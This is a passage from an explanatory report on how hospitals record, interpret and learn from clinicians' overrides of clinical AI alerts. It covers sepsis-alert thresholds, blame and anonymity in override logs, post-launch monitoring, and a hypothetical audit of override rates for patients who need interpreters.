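The alert may have been right that she had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for. If he had typed "dialysis patient" as an override reason, an analyst might have counted it as evidence that the score was too high for people on dialysis, as it was at the invented hospital. Here the protocol for giving fluids needed an exception, and a higher cutoff could have removed a useful warning. A form should therefore let clinicians agree that a patient is at risk but reject the treatment. The log might also not have recorded the disagreement, since the charge nurse had already accepted the alert.

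The consequences of a false alarm also depend on hospital policy. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That would be a far smaller share than for the sepsis models in San Diego or Boston, but he says that staff must check every alert at the bedside, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. This requirement raises H, the harm of a false alarm in the threshold formula, and therefore the right cutoff. The hospital could lower H by letting nurses dismiss some alerts without a bedside check. Kaiser Permanente, which runs the hospital, says that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions.

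Some objections are never logged because clinicians raise them before a tool is in use. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, questioned a chest sensor called BioButton before her hospital introduced it in 2023. She wanted to know how it would perform on different body types and how quickly nurses would have to respond to its alerts. She felt that people saw nurses who asked such questions as resistant to technology. The device's alerts were vague, and the hospital dropped it after a pilot of about a year. UC Davis Health says the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

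Wells and Park (2026) open *AI Comes for Nursing* with a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of several real ones. She spends a week looking for someone on staff with the power to override an AI scheduling system, but finds no one. A composite story can't show how often this happens. But if software has no override button, or only managers can use it, a lack of recorded objections doesn't show that staff agree.

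*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), a Dutch study, has more systematic evidence on responsibility. It reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors or uncertainty when using AI. They wanted information on how to act on an output within their usual work, while the experts concentrated on technical details and performance figures.

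The original interviews were about what information people need and weren't designed to measure fear of blame, and 16 people can't represent a profession. The mismatch still matters for override forms, because a developer may want to know whether the threshold is wrong, while a clinician is more likely to explain what the patient needed. "Gave a smaller amount of fluid because of kidney failure" is a good clinical reason, but someone still has to work out what it means for the threshold.

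Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on a clinician to catch an AI system's mistakes shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The endocrinologist can accept the AI's output, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, or reject it, which means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. Regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but this assumes that busy clinicians can reliably spot errors in systems they can't inspect.

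The argument against relying on clinicians alone is persuasive, since the Kenyan clinicians often adopted potentially harmful advice from AI Consult. But a hospital can still learn from overrides without treating them as its main defence against a bad model. Alur and colleagues found that even physicians who made many mistakes overall had information that the bleeding score lacked.

### The claim that oversight ends at launch

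*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. According to the review, nearly all of the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so it is hard to check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight.

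The headline also overstates the finding. A study may not mention oversight simply because it is about accuracy. Some hospitals clearly do have oversight. Staff at Mass General Brigham read override comments every working day, and Penda Health reviewed its red alerts and coached clinicians on them. But those two are unusually committed, so Yesil may still be right about typical practice.

Other reviews suggest that hospitals have little guidance on monitoring clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* concludes that researchers need to move from arguing that monitoring is desirable to working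 out how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action and how to measure harms such as alert fatigue.

### Learning and discipline

Hospitals have good reasons to record who overrode an alert. An analyst may need to ask a clinician what "not applicable" meant, and an educator may need to help a nurse who keeps missing early sepsis. The number of different clinicians who object to an alert also matters, as the kidney alerts showed. But clinicians who expect to be blamed are likely to choose the most defensible reason on the list. In the *Scientific American* article, one expert who criticised hospitals for introducing unvalidated tools asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional repercussions. None of the nurses in the article describes being disciplined over a logged override, but they can worry about it without having seen it happen.

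Override logs are usually too small to rate individuals fairly. An average San Diego nurse received about 20 alerts in a year, of which only about four would be for patients with sepsis. If a nurse dismissed two of those four, her long-run dismissal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. After five years of the same pattern, the range would still be 27% to 73%. A manager could also easily make a ranking from the capability scores that Singh and colleagues propose.

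Groups are much easier to assess than individuals. Forty new nurses would together receive about 800 alerts a year, of which 160 would be for patients with sepsis. If they dismissed 80 of those 160, their true dismissal rate for such patients would probably be between 42% and 58%. That would justify training all of them without naming anyone.

Hospitals could use several arrangements to make the record more useful for learning:

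| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate comments for the team that maintains the alerts | Clinicians can criticise the alert without writing in the patient's record | It takes an extra step, so few may bother |
| Reports by ward, role or experience | Managers can see patterns without names | In a small group, people can guess who did what |
| Restricted access to names | Staff can ask follow-up questions and offer training | Clinicians have to trust the restriction |
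| Replies to clinicians | Clinicians see that someone reads their reasons | Someone has to write the replies |

Some evidence supports letting clinicians comment separately from overrides. Clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt rarely wrote directly to the team that maintains the alerts, but those comments were more often useful than the ones they left with overrides. This may be because clinicians chose to write them, or because they knew who would read them. A hospital should still collect override reasons, since the separate channel receives too few comments to show how common a problem is.

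A sensible approach would be to give each clinician a code in the analysts' copy of the log. Analysts could then count how many people raised an objection and compare new staff with experienced ones. The software could send a clinician a reply without revealing their name. Two people outside the clinician's line of management could hold the key linking codes to names, and record each use and the reason for it. Reports to managers could leave out any group of fewer than, say, ten clinicians.

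Clinicians could still be disciplined under this arrangement. If a patient is harmed, the hospital will read the chart and the original log, as it would after any other serious incident. But managers would not use override rates to find people to investigate. The hospital should explain this to clinicians and tell them that a court might obtain the original entry.

One NHS trust in England has used disagreements between clinicians and an AI fracture detection system mainly for learning. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist* describes how staff studied these cases, along with lessons from introducing the system, and identified recurring gaps in safety, governance, staffing and monitoring. This approach treats a disagreement as information about the whole system, not just the clinician. Staff used the gaps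 to write a checklist for future AI projects. The trust has tried it on other projects, but nobody has independently validated it.

### Whether overrides differ between groups of patients

Clinicians may also override alerts more often for some patients than for others without good reason. To find out, an analyst again has to compare patients with similar scores and known outcomes.

Suppose a hospital examines 1,000 sepsis alerts with scores from 0.20 to 0.30 and divides the patients by whether they needed an interpreter.

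| | No interpreter needed | Interpreter needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 800 | 200 |
| Alerts overridden | 480 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| Patients with sepsis | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Patients with sepsis whose alert was overridden | 32 (20%) | 16 (40%) |

Sepsis was as common among patients who needed an interpreter as among those who didn't, so a lower rate of sepsis can't justify the more frequent overrides. Among patients who had sepsis, clinicians dismissed alerts for twice as large a share of those who needed an interpreter. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

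Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts might help explain the gap. If they mostly chose "no infection suspected", they may have been unable to ask about symptoms, and the remedy would be faster access to interpreters. Lowering the cutoff for these patients would produce more alerts for clinicians to dismiss. An analyst who trusted the override rate might even raise the cutoff for these patients, whose sepsis staff were already missing.

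Early treatment can also distort this comparison, because clinicians accepted more alerts for patients who spoke the local language. A blinded chart review of both groups would help here too.

No US rule clearly assigns this job to anyone. A federal health care regulation bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through decision support tools. These hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Nonalgorithmic describes this regulation as the only federal protection that remains after HTI-5 for many tools inside the record. But its specific duties focus on the tool's inputs, so a hospital could examine every input and never notice that its staff respond differently to the same score.

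Reviewers also lack a standard method. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends monitoring both override rates and performance across groups of patients, which is a good start if the hospital also combines the two. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists auditing performance by group as an open problem when outcomes arrive late or are scarce. In the example, the result depends on 40 patients with sepsis who needed an interpreter, and a small hospital might take years to see that many.

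Agyei discusses an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their needs and so disadvantaged Black patients. An override audit would miss this kind of unfairness, because when a model scores patients too low, there is often no alert to override.

The hospital's quality or safety department is probably best suited to do this work, because a ward manager has an interest in the result. The department should use the coded log, interpret the findings with clinicians and patients from the affected groups, and publish the totals internally. Small hospitals could pool their data to get enough cases, but only if they record the same groups and define override reasons the same way.
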